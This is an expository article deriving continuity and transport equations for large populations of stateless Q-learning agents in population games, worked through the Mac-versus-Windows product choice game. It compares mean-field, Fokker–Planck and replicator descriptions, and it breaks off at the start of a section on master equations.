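# Continuity and transport equations for large populations of learning agents

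## Learning populations and the idea of a flowing density

A continuity equation describes a quantity that moves but never appears or disappears. Physicists use it for the mass of a fluid and for electric charge. Researchers who study multi-agent learning use the same equation for large populations of agents that all learn at once, such as commuters settling on routes or programs trading in a market. They represent each agent as a point in a space of estimates or strategies. As the agents learn, the points move, and the equation tracks how densely they lie in each part of the space.

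Two simpler approaches have drawbacks. The first is to write a separate equation for every agent. Because each agent's payoff depends on what the others do, N agents give N coupled equations. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, judge that system intractable for large N. The second is to follow only the average agent. This takes little computation, but the average alone may not determine even the direction in which the population moves next, as a small calculation below shows.

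### Population games

A population game is a game among many agents, each too small for its choice to noticeably affect anyone else. The agents are also anonymous, so swapping two agents' labels changes nothing. In road traffic, the standard example, a driver's delay depends on her route and how many others take it, but not on who they are.

There are N agents and m actions. The action shares o = (o_1, …, o_m) are the fractions of the population choosing each action, so they add up to 1. The payoff function R_j(o) gives what an agent earns from action j when the shares are o. The agents play the same game repeatedly. In each round they all choose at the same time, collect their payoffs and learn, and only what they have learned carries over to the next round.

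The running example is the product choice game, which comes from Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*. Agents choose between two kinds of computer, Mac (action 1) and Windows (action 2), with payoffs

R_1 = 0.5 + o_1  and  R_2 = 1 − 1.5 o_1.

As more people own Macs, a Mac becomes more valuable, which economists call a network effect, and Windows becomes less valuable. If o_1 is the share of people who own a Mac, the two products have equal payoffs when 0.5 + o_1 = 1 − 1.5 o_1. This happens at o_1 = 0.2, where both payoffs are 0.7. This 20% share is the critical mass, above which a Mac has the higher payoff and below which Windows does.

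Everyone owning a Mac and everyone owning Windows are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing its choice alone. If everyone owns a Mac, each agent earns 1.5 and a lone switcher to Windows would get −0.5. If everyone owns Windows, each earns 1 and a lone switcher to Mac would get 0.5. If agents knew both payoffs and gradually switched to the better one, Mac would win whenever it started above 20%. Learning agents have to find out the payoffs, so starting above 20% does not guarantee that Mac wins.

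### Q-learning and softmax choice

The agents here do not know the payoff functions and do not watch one another. Each keeps one number per action, its action value or Q-value q_j, as a running estimate of what that action pays. After playing action j and receiving a payoff r, the agent moves that one estimate a fraction α of the way towards r:

q_j ← q_j + α(r − q_j).

The fraction α is the learning rate. Researchers call the update asynchronous because it leaves the values of the actions the agent did not play unchanged. General Q-learning has another term, a discounted estimate of what the agent can earn from the situation its action leads to. In a repeated population game, the next situation is always the same game, so researchers drop this term and call the method stateless Q-learning.

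The agent must then turn its values into a choice. Under softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, it plays action j with probability

p_j(q) = exp(τ q_j) / Σ_k exp(τ q_k).

The selectivity τ sets how strongly the agent favours the action it values more. At τ = 0 it picks at random, and when τ is large, it almost always plays the highest-valued action. Hu and colleagues use the formula above and call τ a temperature. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) uses exp(q/τ) instead, so a high τ means more random choice, and τ in one convention corresponds to 1/τ in the other.

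Suppose α = 0.1, τ = 3, and 25% of the population currently owns a Mac. The payoff is then 0.75 for Mac and 0.625 for Windows. An agent with values (−0.4, 0) and an agent with values (0.6, 1.0) both choose Mac with probability 23.1%, because softmax choice depends only on the gap between the values, which is 0.4 in both cases.

| Values before the round | If it plays Mac | If it plays Windows | Average chance of Mac next round |
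| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.4, 0) | q_1 rises to −0.285; chance of Mac 29.8% | q_2 rises to 0.0625; chance of Mac 20.0% | 22.3% |
| (0.6, 1.0) | q_1 rises to 0.615; chance of Mac 24.0% | q_2 falls to 0.9625; chance of Mac 25.2% | 24.9% |

Mac is the better product in this round, but the agent with the low values becomes less likely to choose it, on average. This agent underrates both products, and because it chooses Windows about three times in four, it mostly raises its estimate of Windows. The other agent overrates Windows, so most of its rounds lower that estimate and push it towards Mac. The same thing can happen to a whole population. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, about a quarter of the agents chose Mac at the start, which is above the critical mass, but the Mac share still fell for around 50 rounds before rising.

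A single Q-learner is much easier to reason about in a fixed environment than among other learners. In a fixed environment, its values provably converge if it updates every action enough times and its learning rate shrinks to zero. This guarantee no longer holds among other learners, because the payoffs shift as everyone else learns. Bloembergen and colleagues describe each agent as pursuing a moving target.

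### The continuity equation in one dimension and in several

The table suggests that the Mac share alone is too little information to describe the population well. A good description needs the number of agents holding each pair of values and how fast those agents' values are changing. A density and a velocity give this information, and a standard equation from physics links them.

Start with cars on a long road without exits. Let f(x, t) be the density of cars at position x, as a fraction of all cars per kilometre, and let v(x, t) be their speed there. Now watch a short stretch from x to x + Δx for a short time Δt. The cars that enter at the left end are those within a distance v(x, t)Δt of it, and they make up a fraction f(x, t) v(x, t) Δt of the total. By the same reasoning a fraction f(x + Δx, t) v(x + Δx, t) Δt leaves at the right end. No car appears or vanishes in between, so the fraction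 on the stretch changes by inflow minus outflow:

[f(x, t + Δt) − f(x, t)] Δx = [f(x, t) v(x, t) − f(x + Δx, t) v(x + Δx, t)] Δt.

Divide by Δx Δt, let both shrink to zero, and the result is

∂f/∂t = −∂(f v)/∂x.

The product f v is the flux, the amount passing a point per unit of time. Density falls wherever more flows out than in.

For learning agents, the line of possible action values takes the place of the road. Suppose each agent has a single action that always gives a reward of 0.5. An agent with value q then moves at velocity v = α(0.5 − q), so agents drift towards 0.5 from both sides and slow down as they approach it. If they start spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 everywhere on that interval. With α = 0.1, after ten units of time they occupy an interval of width e^(−1), or about 0.37, still centred on 0.5. The density has risen to about 2.7 because the same agents are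 in a smaller space. Over time it approaches a spike at 0.5.

With m actions an agent's position is a point q = (q_1, …, q_m), and the stretch of road becomes a small box with a pair of opposite faces for each action. In 2019 Hu, Leung and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, derived their equation for Q-learners in just this way, by counting the agents that cross each of the 2m faces. Each pair of faces contributes one term of the kind above, and the terms add up to

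∂f/∂t + ∇·(f v) = 0,

where ∇·(f v) is shorthand for ∂(f v_1)/∂q_1 + … + ∂(f v_m)/∂q_m, the divergence of the flux. In the product choice game the space is a plane, the box is a small rectangle, and the sum has two terms.

Cars at the same spot can share a speed, but two learning agents with identical values may play different actions, so their values change in different directions. The velocity field v is therefore an expected rate of change. For a Q-learner, the component v_j is α p_j(q)(R_j(o) − q_j), which the next section derives.

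The continuity equation requires more than a constant population size. It also requires agents to move continuously, passing through all the values in between. A model in which agents jumped from loving Windows to loving Mac in a single round would keep the number of agents constant but violate the equation. For Q-learners, continuous movement is a reasonable idealisation when α is small, because each round then changes a value only slightly.

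### Diffusion, and three names for one equation

Random motion adds another term. Suppose two neighbouring intervals hold 100 and 60 agents, and that random kicks send a tenth of each group across the boundary between them. Ten agents cross one way and six the other, a net flow of four towards the emptier side. Nobody is aiming for the emptier side. It gains because the fuller side has more agents to send. The net flow is proportional to the steepness of the density, and when the kicks are equally strong everywhere the equation becomes

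∂f/∂t = −∂(f v)/∂x + D ∂²f/∂x²,

with a diffusion coefficient D that measures the strength of the kicks. This is the Fokker–Planck equation in its simplest form. In the example of the single action paying 0.5, drift alone squeezes the population into a spike. With diffusion the population settles into a bell curve instead, with variance D/α. For α = 0.1 and D = 0.001 that is a standard deviation of 0.1, so the agents never quite agree.

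Such kicks can come from noise in the payoffs or from the agents' own random choices, which separate learners that start with equal values. Some models of learning keep the diffusion term. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, derive a Fokker–Planck-type equation for agents who learn whether to enter a market of limited capacity. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), the diffusion strength includes a factor x²(1 − x)², where x is the agent's strategy, so agents with x near 0 or 1 hardly spread.

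With zero diffusion, the Fokker–Planck equation reduces to the continuity equation, which explains some of the confusion over names. Hu and colleagues called their 2019 result a Fokker–Planck equation with zero diffusion. For their 2022 model, they used the term "continuity equation" and described agent mass flowing through the space of Q-values. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) has a "mean-field transport equation" for the density of Q-values. These equations have the same form, though their velocity fields differ in detail.

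Mathematicians are stricter about the last of these names. Ambrosio and Trevisan (2015), in *Lecture notes on the DiPerna-Lions theory in abstract measure spaces*, reserve "transport equation" for

∂w/∂t + v·∇w = c w,

which describes a label w that the flow carries along while it grows or decays at a rate c. Expanding the product in the continuity equation gives ∂f/∂t + v·∇f = −f ∇·v. The two therefore coincide when c = −∇·v, and in general not otherwise. The difference has practical consequences. In the single-action example ∇·v = −0.1, so c must be 0.1. Someone who took "transport" to mean c = 0 would leave the density at 1 while the occupied interval shrank to 0.37, and 63% of the agents would be missing after ten units of time. When a paper on learning uses the word, it nearly always means the version that conserves agents.

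### Mean-field reasoning

An agent's velocity depends on the payoffs, the payoffs depend on the action shares, and the shares depend on what all the agents are doing. The method for resolving this circular dependence comes from the theory of magnets and predates the study of learning agents.

In a ferromagnet such as iron, each molecule is a small magnet that its neighbours push into line. These interactions are too numerous to track individually. Weiss (1907), in *L'hypothèse du champ moléculaire et la propriété ferromagnétique*, supposed that the surrounding molecules act on each molecule like a uniform magnetic field, pointing along the overall magnetisation and proportional to it. The problem then reduces to a single molecule in a field, with the condition that the field must produce the same magnetisation that generates it. Weiss tested the resulting curve of magnetisation against temperature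 on magnetite, from the temperature of dry ice up to the point where its magnetism disappears, and only the coldest measurement deviated slightly.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, restates the step for a model in which each of many spins points up (+1) or down (−1). Weiss in effect replaced the fluctuating values of a spin's neighbours with their statistical average. Without an outside field, the average spin s must satisfy s = tanh(Kz s), where K is the strength of the coupling between neighbours and z is each spin's number of neighbours. If Kz is at most 1, the only solution is s = 0 and there is no magnet. If Kz is 1.5, two more solutions appear near +0.86 and −0.86, and s = 0 becomes unstable. The product choice game is similar in its payoffs, with two self-sustaining states and an unstable balance at 20% between them.

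For learning agents, the average is the set of action shares. Given the density f, the share of action j is o_j = ∫ p_j(q) f(q, t) dq, the probability of choosing j averaged over the population. The shares determine the payoffs, which determine the velocity field that moves the density. Weiss looked for a state that reproduces itself, whereas a learning model applies this feedback continuously and follows the density over time.

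The replacement works better when many others act on each individual. Kadanoff points out that with only a few neighbours the real field varies rapidly, and its average represents it poorly. For spins in a single line, mean-field theory wrongly predicts a magnet. The replacement suits population games better because their payoffs depend on population-wide shares by definition, so the only error in the shares comes from chance. With 1,000 agents choosing independently and an expected Mac share of 20%, the actual share in a given round is typically within about 1.3 percentage points of that, and a 1.3-point difference changes the payoff of Windows by about 0.02. With 20 agents, the difference can be about 9 points, which changes the payoff by 0.13. This payoff error is small compared with the payoff gap of 2 when everyone owns a Mac, but slightly larger than the gap of 0.125 at a Mac share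 of 25%, so near the critical mass chance alone can decide which product has the higher payoff in a given round.

The 2019 model of Hu and colleagues relies more heavily on the approximation, because its agents play two-player games against m randomly drawn opponents (m here is the number of opponents, not actions) and the mean-field step replaces those opponents with one fictitious player who uses the population's average policy. In simulations with 1,000 agents, populations behaved similarly whether each agent met 50 opponents per round or all 999 others, so 50 opponents seem to be enough, at least for the games tested.

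*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general conditions for this reasoning. The agents must be statistically interchangeable, no single agent may have much influence on the others, and the population must be large enough for its actual distribution to converge to the mean-field distribution. Agents on a network who respond to a few fixed neighbours fit the second condition poorly, much as the spins in Kadanoff's line do.

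The density has a precedent in the kinetic theory of gases. A physicist studying a gas tracks the fraction of molecules near a given position and velocity, rather than following each molecule. Every molecule is a point in a six-dimensional space, and the theory describes how the density of these points changes. Collisions change a molecule's velocity abruptly, so the equation for a gas needs an extra term for molecules that jump from one velocity to another. The equation for learners that take small steps needs no such term. These learners resemble particles that act on each other through a smooth common field, and *The Emergence of Socio-Economic Structure* (2025) applies that version of kinetic theory to economic agents, each of which responds to the smoothed-out distribution of all the others.

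### Why these are not mean-field games

The term "mean-field game" refers to a different theory, introduced by Lasry and Lions and, at the same time, by Huang, Malhamé and Caines, in which agents plan ahead. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, describe the solution of such a game as a pair of functions. One is the value function u(t, x), the best that an agent at position x can still achieve between time t and the end of the game at time T. It solves an equation of Hamilton–Jacobi type backward from the known payoff at T. The other is the population density, which solves a Fokker–Planck equation forward from its initial state. Computing u requires the whole future of the density, and computing the density requires u, so one has to find complete histories of both that are consistent with each other, rather than step forward from time zero.

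In the product choice game, a planner of this kind might buy a Mac when only 10% of people own one, because she expects the share to grow. A Q-learner has no expectations about the future. It keeps two numbers that summarise past payoffs, and its later behaviour depends only on those numbers and the payoffs it receives. The density equation for Q-learners therefore needs only an initial density and no information from later times. Hu and colleagues avoided the term "mean field games" in 2020 for this reason, and also because most work on learning in such games is about whether agents reach an equilibrium, with little on how they get there.

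Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo find it unrealistic that agents could compute the equilibrium, and they study how agents might learn it by playing the whole game many times. In each repetition, every agent still solves the backward equation afresh, using the average of the population histories it has seen so far. By contrast, all the equations in the system that Hu and colleagues described in 2019 run forward in time. They wrote that it has a "backward-forward structure", but by "backward" they meant that agents adjust to payoffs they have already received.

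### Three ways to describe the same population

There are three main ways to model a population of learners, and they differ in how much of it they throw away.

| Description | What it keeps | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-based simulation | Every agent's values and every random choice | Nothing, but each run is only one of many possible histories |
| Density with a continuity equation | How many agents hold each combination of values | Which agent is which, and the scatter from random choices |
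| Replicator equation | The action shares, or one policy common to all agents | The values behind the policies, and most differences between agents |

An agent-based simulation applies the original learning rule to every agent in every round. It is the standard for judging the other two, but it requires repeated runs. Hu and colleagues averaged 100 runs of 1,000 agents for each comparison. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses terms from fluid mechanics, calling it the "Lagrangian" view to follow the individuals and the "Eulerian" view to watch the density at fixed points of the space.

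Using the density does not always save computation. A grid of 100 by 100 points for two action values holds 10,000 numbers, five times as many as a simulation of 1,000 agents stores. But the density gives a single answer without random noise, and the amount of computation is the same for a thousand agents or a billion. The advantage shrinks fast as the number of actions grows, since ten actions at the same resolution would take 100^10 grid points.

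The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, is far smaller. In it, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With two actions, the equation tracks only one number, the share of one of the actions. The two agents in the table of updates above have the same policy and face the same payoffs, so a replicator equation gives them the same next step, although one is moving away from Mac and the other towards it.

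## Deriving the equation for a population of Q-learners

The derivation has four steps: choose the variable that describes an agent, work out how that variable changes on average in one round, write the conservation law for the population, and express the action shares in terms of the density so that no other unknown remains. The Q-learning rule is used mainly in the second step, which gives the velocity field.

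### Choosing what to track

The variable has to contain everything about an agent that affects its next step. A policy does not. Under softmax choice with two actions, an agent's policy depends only on the gap g = q_1 − q_2, so a model could do without the separate values if the gap's future depended only on the gap. On average, though, the gap changes at the rate

α[p_1(R_1 − q_1) − p_2(R_2 − q_2)].

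The probabilities p_1 and p_2 are functions of g, but p_1 q_1 − p_2 q_2 is not, so two agents that start with the same gap can end up with different gaps. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found that the same terms remained when they tried to reduce two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma to their gaps. If agents updated both values in every round, p_1 and p_2 would no longer multiply the updates, and the gap would change at the rate α(R_1 − R_2 − g), so it would be enough to describe each agent.

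So the variable is the full vector q. Given the current action shares, an agent's next values depend only on its present values and its random choice. To turn N such vectors into a density, Hu and colleagues in 2020 started from the fraction of agents whose values lie at or below given levels. They assumed that this fraction approaches a smooth function F(q, t) as N grows. The density f is the mixed partial derivative of F with respect to all the values. In the product choice game, f(q, t) dq_1 dq_2 is the fraction of agents whose values lie in a small rectangle at q.

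The same f is also the probability density for the values of one agent drawn at random. The derivation computes an expectation for this random agent and interprets it as an average over the population. This is justified only if the agents behave almost independently once the action shares are given. Results that establish this for large N are called propagation of chaos, and *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* lists such a result among the requirements of any mean-field argument. Hu and colleagues simply take N → ∞ as a working assumption.

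### The expected change in one agent's values

Take an agent with values q when the action shares are o. With probability p_j(q) it plays action j, receives R_j(o), and moves q_j by α(R_j(o) − q_j). With probability 1 − p_j(q) it plays something else and q_j stays put. The expected change per round is therefore

v_j(q, o) = α p_j(q)(R_j(o) − q_j).

The bracket is the error in the agent's estimate. The factor p_j(q) appears because updating is asynchronous. An agent that plays an action in one round out of ten corrects its estimate for that action a tenth as fast as an agent that plays it every round.

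For a worked case, take α = 0.1, τ = 3 and a Mac share of o_1 = 0.25 in the product choice game, and an agent at q = (0, 0.4). Mac pays 0.75 and Windows pays 0.625. The agent chooses Mac with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 × 0.4)) = 0.2315 and Windows with probability 0.7685. Hence

v_1 = 0.1 × 0.2315 × (0.75 − 0) = 0.0174,
v_2 = 0.1 × 0.7685 × (0.625 − 0.4) = 0.0173.

The agent underrates Mac by 0.75 and Windows by only 0.225, but it tries Windows more than three times as often, so both estimates rise at nearly the same speed and the gap between them barely changes. The two agents in the earlier table have the same gap but drift in opposite directions, and (0, 0.4) is very close to the level at which the drift changes sign.

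Changing the factor p_j(q) changes this picture a good deal, even with everything else held fixed:

| Factor in front of (R_j − q_j), besides α | v_1 | v_2 | Drift in the agent's chance of Mac, in percentage points per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own probability p_j(q) | 0.0174 | 0.0173 | +0.004 |
| 1, as if it updated every action each round | 0.0750 | 0.0225 | +2.8 |
| The population's share o_j | 0.0188 | 0.0169 | +0.10 |

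The last column is the drift in the limit of small steps. (At α = 0.1 the steps are not that small, and their finite size adds about 0.07 points in the first row.)

The second row corresponds to a mistake made in published work. According to Goll and colleagues, Tuyls and co-workers implicitly assumed in 2003 that a Q-learner updates all its values at every step, and some later papers used the resulting model without noting the discrepancy. To show how large the error can be, Goll and colleagues simulated two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of 0.01 and initial cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The model without the factor settles within a few hundred steps, but the simulated learners seemed to settle on mutual cooperation and left it only after about two million steps. A model with the factor restored reproduces this long delay. An agent that rarely plays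 an action rarely updates its estimate of that action's value, so an outdated estimate can persist for a very long time.

The equation derived here does not cover that experiment, because the agents also counted future payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.8. With the discount factor at zero, which matches stateless Q-learning, the learners took different paths from the simplified model but ended up around the same point. The formula for v_j makes this plausible. Under softmax choice, p_j(q) is never zero, so v_j vanishes only where q_j = R_j(o), just as it would without the factor p_j(q). Including p_j(q) therefore keeps the same resting points but changes the speed and direction of movement everywhere else.

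The third row comes from *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*. The paper first derives the expected change using the agent's own probability, as above, and then replaces that probability with the population average. Near (0, 0.4) this makes little difference, because the agent's own 23% is close to the population's 25%. But an agent at (−1, 0.4) dislikes Macs and picks one only 1.5% of the time. Its estimate of Mac should rise by 0.0026 per round, but in the averaged version it rises by 0.044, about 17 times as fast. The substitution therefore removes the slow correction of rarely tried actions, which is most of what distinguishes Q-learning from synchronous updating. The paper's predicted cooperation levels still stayed within a few hundredths of its simulations, so the error must have been small on average in the games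 it tested, though it may not be small in a population with many strongly committed agents.

### Counting agents through the faces of a box

Now that every point has a velocity, we can derive the conservation law by counting the agents that enter and leave a small box, as we did for the cars on the road. Hu and colleagues (2019) used a box that, for two actions, is a rectangle with its lower left corner at q and sides dq_1 and dq_2. It contains N f(q, t) dq_1 dq_2 agents.

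The agents that cross the left side during a short time dt come from a strip of area v_1 dt dq_2, so there are N f v_1 dt dq_2 of them. The same expression, evaluated at q_1 + dq_1, gives the number that leave through the right side, and the bottom and top sides work the same way with v_2 and dq_1. A negative velocity turns entry into exit. Setting the change equal to entries minus exits, dividing by N dq_1 dq_2 dt and letting the box and the time interval shrink gives

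∂f/∂t = −∂(f v_1)/∂q_1 − ∂(f v_2)/∂q_2.

Suppose, for example, that there are a million agents and the density around (0, 0.4) is 1, so a square there with sides of 0.01 contains 100 agents. Per unit of time, about 173.6 agents enter from the left and 175.3 leave on the right, while 172.9 enter from below and 166.4 leave at the top. The square gains about five agents, so its density rises by about 5%.

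In the Mac direction the agents are spreading out. An agent with a slightly higher estimate of Mac chooses Mac slightly more often, so its estimate rises faster than those of its neighbours. In the Windows direction the agents bunch together, because those with higher estimates have less left to correct. At this point the bunching is stronger than the spreading. If the velocity had no factor p_j(q), agents would bunch together in both directions at every point.

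The box argument moves every agent near q at the average velocity, although no individual agent moves that way. In one round, an agent at (0, 0.4) moves either 0.075 in the Mac direction or 0.0225 in the Windows direction. The count of agents crossing a side of the box is still right when the density hardly changes over the length of a step. Of the agents within 0.075 of the left side, about 23% play Mac and cross it, which is as many as if all the agents within 0.0174 had crossed. But a step of 0.075 carries an agent right over a box with sides of 0.01, so the argument needs steps much shorter than the box, and the box itself has to shrink to nothing. The 2019 paper handles this by replacing the expected change per round with a rate of change in continuous time, but it does not show what this replacement leaves out.

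### The test-function route

In their 2022 derivation, Hu and colleagues start from the discrete learning rule and keep the leftover terms until the last step. Instead of a box, they use a test function θ(q), which can be any smooth function of an agent's values. They work out how the population average of θ changes in one round in two ways, then compare the results.

Let δ be the time between rounds, and let each round correct a fraction δα of the error rather than α. Smaller δ means more frequent rounds with smaller corrections, so the total correction per unit of time stays about the same. An agent at q that plays action j moves to q + δα(R_j − q_j)e_j, where e_j is the unit vector in direction j. After the round, the average of θ is therefore

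∫ f(q, t) Σ_j p_j(q) θ(q + δα(R_j − q_j)e_j) dq.

The step is small, so a Taylor expansion gives

θ(q + δα(R_j − q_j)e_j) = θ(q) + δα(R_j − q_j) ∂θ/∂q_j + ½δ²α²(R_j − q_j)² ∂²θ/∂q_j² + …

The first term reproduces the old average, because the probabilities p_j(q) add up to 1. Subtract it and divide by δ. The rate at which the average of θ changes is

α ∫ f Σ_j p_j(R_j − q_j) ∂θ/∂q_j dq + (α²δ/2) ∫ f Σ_j p_j(R_j − q_j)² ∂²θ/∂q_j² dq + …

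The first integral contains exactly the velocity field. The second has the factor α²δ/2, so it vanishes as δ → 0, and the higher terms vanish faster. This limit is the only point in the derivation where we neglect the finite size of a learning step. In a real population δ = 1, so the factor is α²/2, which is small compared with α but not zero.

Some models keep the second-order effects. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen include the random fluctuations of each agent's update, which gives a Fokker–Planck equation.

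The other way to compute the change in the average is to hold θ fixed and let the density change, which gives ∫ θ ∂f/∂t dq. Equating the two results in the limit yields

∫ θ ∂f/∂t dq = ∫ f Σ_j v_j ∂θ/∂q_j dq.

This already determines how every population average evolves, but the derivatives fall on θ rather than on f. Integration by parts moves them. In each direction,

∫ f v_j ∂θ/∂q_j dq_j = [f v_j θ] − ∫ θ ∂(f v_j)/∂q_j dq_j,

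where the square bracket is the difference between the values at plus and minus infinity. Hu and colleagues remove it with the boundary condition that f tends to 0 as q_1 and q_2 go to ±∞. Strictly, f has to vanish fast enough to outweigh v_j, which grows in proportion to q_j, and whatever θ does out there.

For Q-learners, the boundary term is easy to eliminate. Each update replaces a value with a weighted average of the old value and a payoff. If the payoffs and initial values are bounded, no value can leave the smallest interval containing both, and f is zero outside it. In the product choice game, all payoffs lie between −0.5 and 1.5, so agents that start with values between −1.5 and 1.5 stay between those limits. The proof in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* instead removes the boundary term by allowing only test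 functions that are zero outside a bounded region. That proof also assumes from the start that a representative agent follows the velocity field in continuous time, so the second-order term never appears and readers cannot see what was dropped.

With the boundary term gone,

∫ θ [∂f/∂t + Σ_j ∂(f v_j)/∂q_j] dq = 0

for every test function θ. If the square bracket were positive in some small region, a θ that is a narrow bump over that region and zero elsewhere would make the integral positive. So the bracket must be zero everywhere, which is the continuity equation again.

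The two routes agree, but the test-function route gives more. Particular choices of θ turn the intermediate formula into equations for quantities of interest. With θ = 1 it confirms that the total number of agents is constant. With θ = q_1 it gives the drift of the average estimate of Mac, α ∫ f p_1(R_1 − q_1) dq. With θ = p_1 it gives the rate of change of the Mac share itself, which for softmax choice between two actions is

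do_1/dt = τ ∫ f p_1 p_2 (v_1 − v_2) dq.

Each agent contributes to the integral according to how fast its estimate of Mac is rising relative to its estimate of Windows. The weight p_1 p_2 is largest for undecided agents and close to zero for committed ones. Because of this weighting, the Mac share can fall even while Mac has the higher payoff. The integral depends on the whole density, so it cannot be written in terms of o_1 alone.

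In the limit δ → 0, every component of the velocity is proportional to α, so α only sets how fast the density evolves. If the payoff functions do not change with time, halving α makes the population pass through the same sequence of densities at half the speed. The equation therefore gives the same result for a hundred rounds at α = 0.1 as for a thousand at α = 0.01. In a simulation the results differ because the first run takes fewer and larger random steps.

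### Closing the system

The velocity still contains the action shares, which so far have been treated as given. The last step computes them from the density. An agent at q plays action j with probability p_j(q), and in an infinite population the law of large numbers turns the average probability into the actual share. The complete model is

∂f/∂t + Σ_j ∂/∂q_j [α p_j(q)(R_j(o) − q_j) f] = 0,

o_j(t) = ∫ p_j(q) f(q, t) dq,

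together with an initial density f(q, 0). The second line is the self-consistency condition: the shares that set the payoffs must be the shares that the agents' own values produce.

In 2019, Hu and colleagues wrote the velocity as a separate equation, giving a system of three equations. All three run forward in time from the initial density, despite the system's "backward-forward" label.

The self-consistency condition makes the equation nonlinear. In the product choice game, the payoff of Mac is 0.5 + ∫ p_1 f dq, so the flux in the Mac direction contains f multiplied by an integral of f. One therefore cannot solve the equation for two groups separately and add the solutions. If nearly everyone in one population chooses Mac and nearly everyone in another chooses Windows, the average payoff is about 1.5 in the first and about 1 in the second. When equal numbers of each are put into one population,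 the Mac share is a half, so the payoff is 1.0 for Mac and 0.25 for Windows. The values of agents in both groups then change in response to these new payoffs.

The equation is also nonlocal: the velocity at one point depends on the density everywhere. A Q-learner's velocity depends on what the whole population is choosing, rather than on how many agents hold similar values, whereas in many models of road traffic a driver's speed depends on how many cars are nearby. For example, if agents with values far from (0, 0.4) change their choices so that the Mac share rises from 25% to 35%, the payoff of Windows falls from 0.625 to 0.475. For an agent at (0, 0.4), v_2 then falls by two-thirds, from 0.0173 to 0.0058, although the density nearby has not changed. The density affects the velocity only through the m shares, of which m − 1 are independent. For given shares the equation is an ordinary linear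 transport equation, which makes the model much more manageable than its nonlinearity suggests.

### From sampled opponents to any population game

The 2019 model had to justify computing payoffs from a population average, because each of its agents meets only m sampled opponents (m is again the number of opponents here). Let U_jk be the payoff of action j against action k. An opponent z has its own policy x_z, which Hu and colleagues write as the population's mean policy x̄ plus a deviation Δx_z. The agent's expected payoff against its m opponents is then the payoff against x̄ plus a correction proportional to the average of the m deviations. As m grows, these deviations cancel. Dropping the correction leaves

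R_j = Σ_k U_jk x̄_k,

the payoff against the fictitious average player.

Hu and colleagues present this as an approximation that improves with the number of opponents, m. That is true for a particular set of opponents, but the deviations cancel when averaged over the random draw, even for m = 1, because the payoff is linear in the opponent's policy. In a game from their experiments, two agents each choose left or right and get 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. If 60% of the population chooses left, the average payoff for left is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Against a single random opponent, the payoff is always 1 or −1, but its mean is still 0.2. With 50 opponents, the payoff is typically within about 0.14 of that mean.

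The number of opponents therefore affects the noise and leaves the velocity field alone, as Leung, Hu and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, confirmed by working out the random part as well. For every m they obtain the same expected change as the 2019 model. The variance of the change in q_j has two parts. One is

α²(R_j − q_j)² p_j(1 − p_j),

which comes from the agent's own random choice of action. The other is α² p_j/m times the variance of the payoff against one random opponent. The 2019 model sets both to zero. Only the second disappears when m is large, so playing against everyone does not make an individual learner's path deterministic. Leung and colleagues also found that the changes in an agent's different values are correlated, since playing one action means not updating the others.

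The 2022 model of Hu and colleagues contains the 2019 one. Replacing x̄ with the action shares in the formula for R_j turns every symmetric two-player game into a population game with payoffs R_j(o) = Σ_k U_jk o_k. In the left–right game, for example, the payoff of left is 2o_1 − 1. Not every population game can be written as a matrix game, because matrix games only produce payoffs that are linear in the shares. In the El Farol bar game, which Hu and colleagues also tested, the payoff of going to the bar is 1 if fewer than 60% of agents go and −1 otherwise, a jump that no table of pairwise payoffs can reproduce. The continuity equation requires only a number R_j(o) for each action at each moment, so payoffs can be nonlinear and can even change during play. In one version of the product choice game, the payoff of Windows switches from 1 − 1.5o_1 to 1.5 − o_1 after the tenth round.

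The choice rule can also be changed, because the test-function argument does not depend on the softmax rule used in the examples above. The argument requires the probabilities p_j(q) to add up to 1 and to depend only on the agent's current values, and the product f v_j to be smooth enough to differentiate. Hu and colleagues replaced softmax with a rule from behavioural economics that uses powers of the values instead of exponentials, and the equation kept its form. A different rule changes p_j(q) in two places, the velocity and the integral for the shares.

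The agents can start with any Q-values, but they must share the same learning rate and choice rule. If half of them had α = 0.1 and the other half α = 0.01, two agents at the same point would have different expected velocities, and a single density would not distinguish them. Such a population needs a separate density for each group, with the groups coupled through the common action shares.

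## Adapting the equation to other learning rules

The Q-learning derivation used the learning rule almost only to find the velocity field. In 2020 Hu and colleagues proved a general theorem to the same effect. Suppose each agent carries a vector z of d numbers that its learning rule keeps updating (they call these its critical parameters). For a Q-learner they are the action values, and for other learners they may be choice probabilities or regrets. Suppose also that every agent's vector obeys the same differential equation

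dz/dt = v(z, r, I, t), with r = g(z, t),

where r is the agent's payoff and I is any further information that all agents share. Then the density of agents obeys

∂f/∂t + Σ_j ∂(f v_j)/∂z_j = 0.

Learning rates and selectivities enter v as constants. Researchers had already derived the single-agent equations for many learning rules, and the theorem turns each equation into a population model.

### Gain minus loss

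Hu and colleagues started from a master equation, which balances arrivals against departures at each point:

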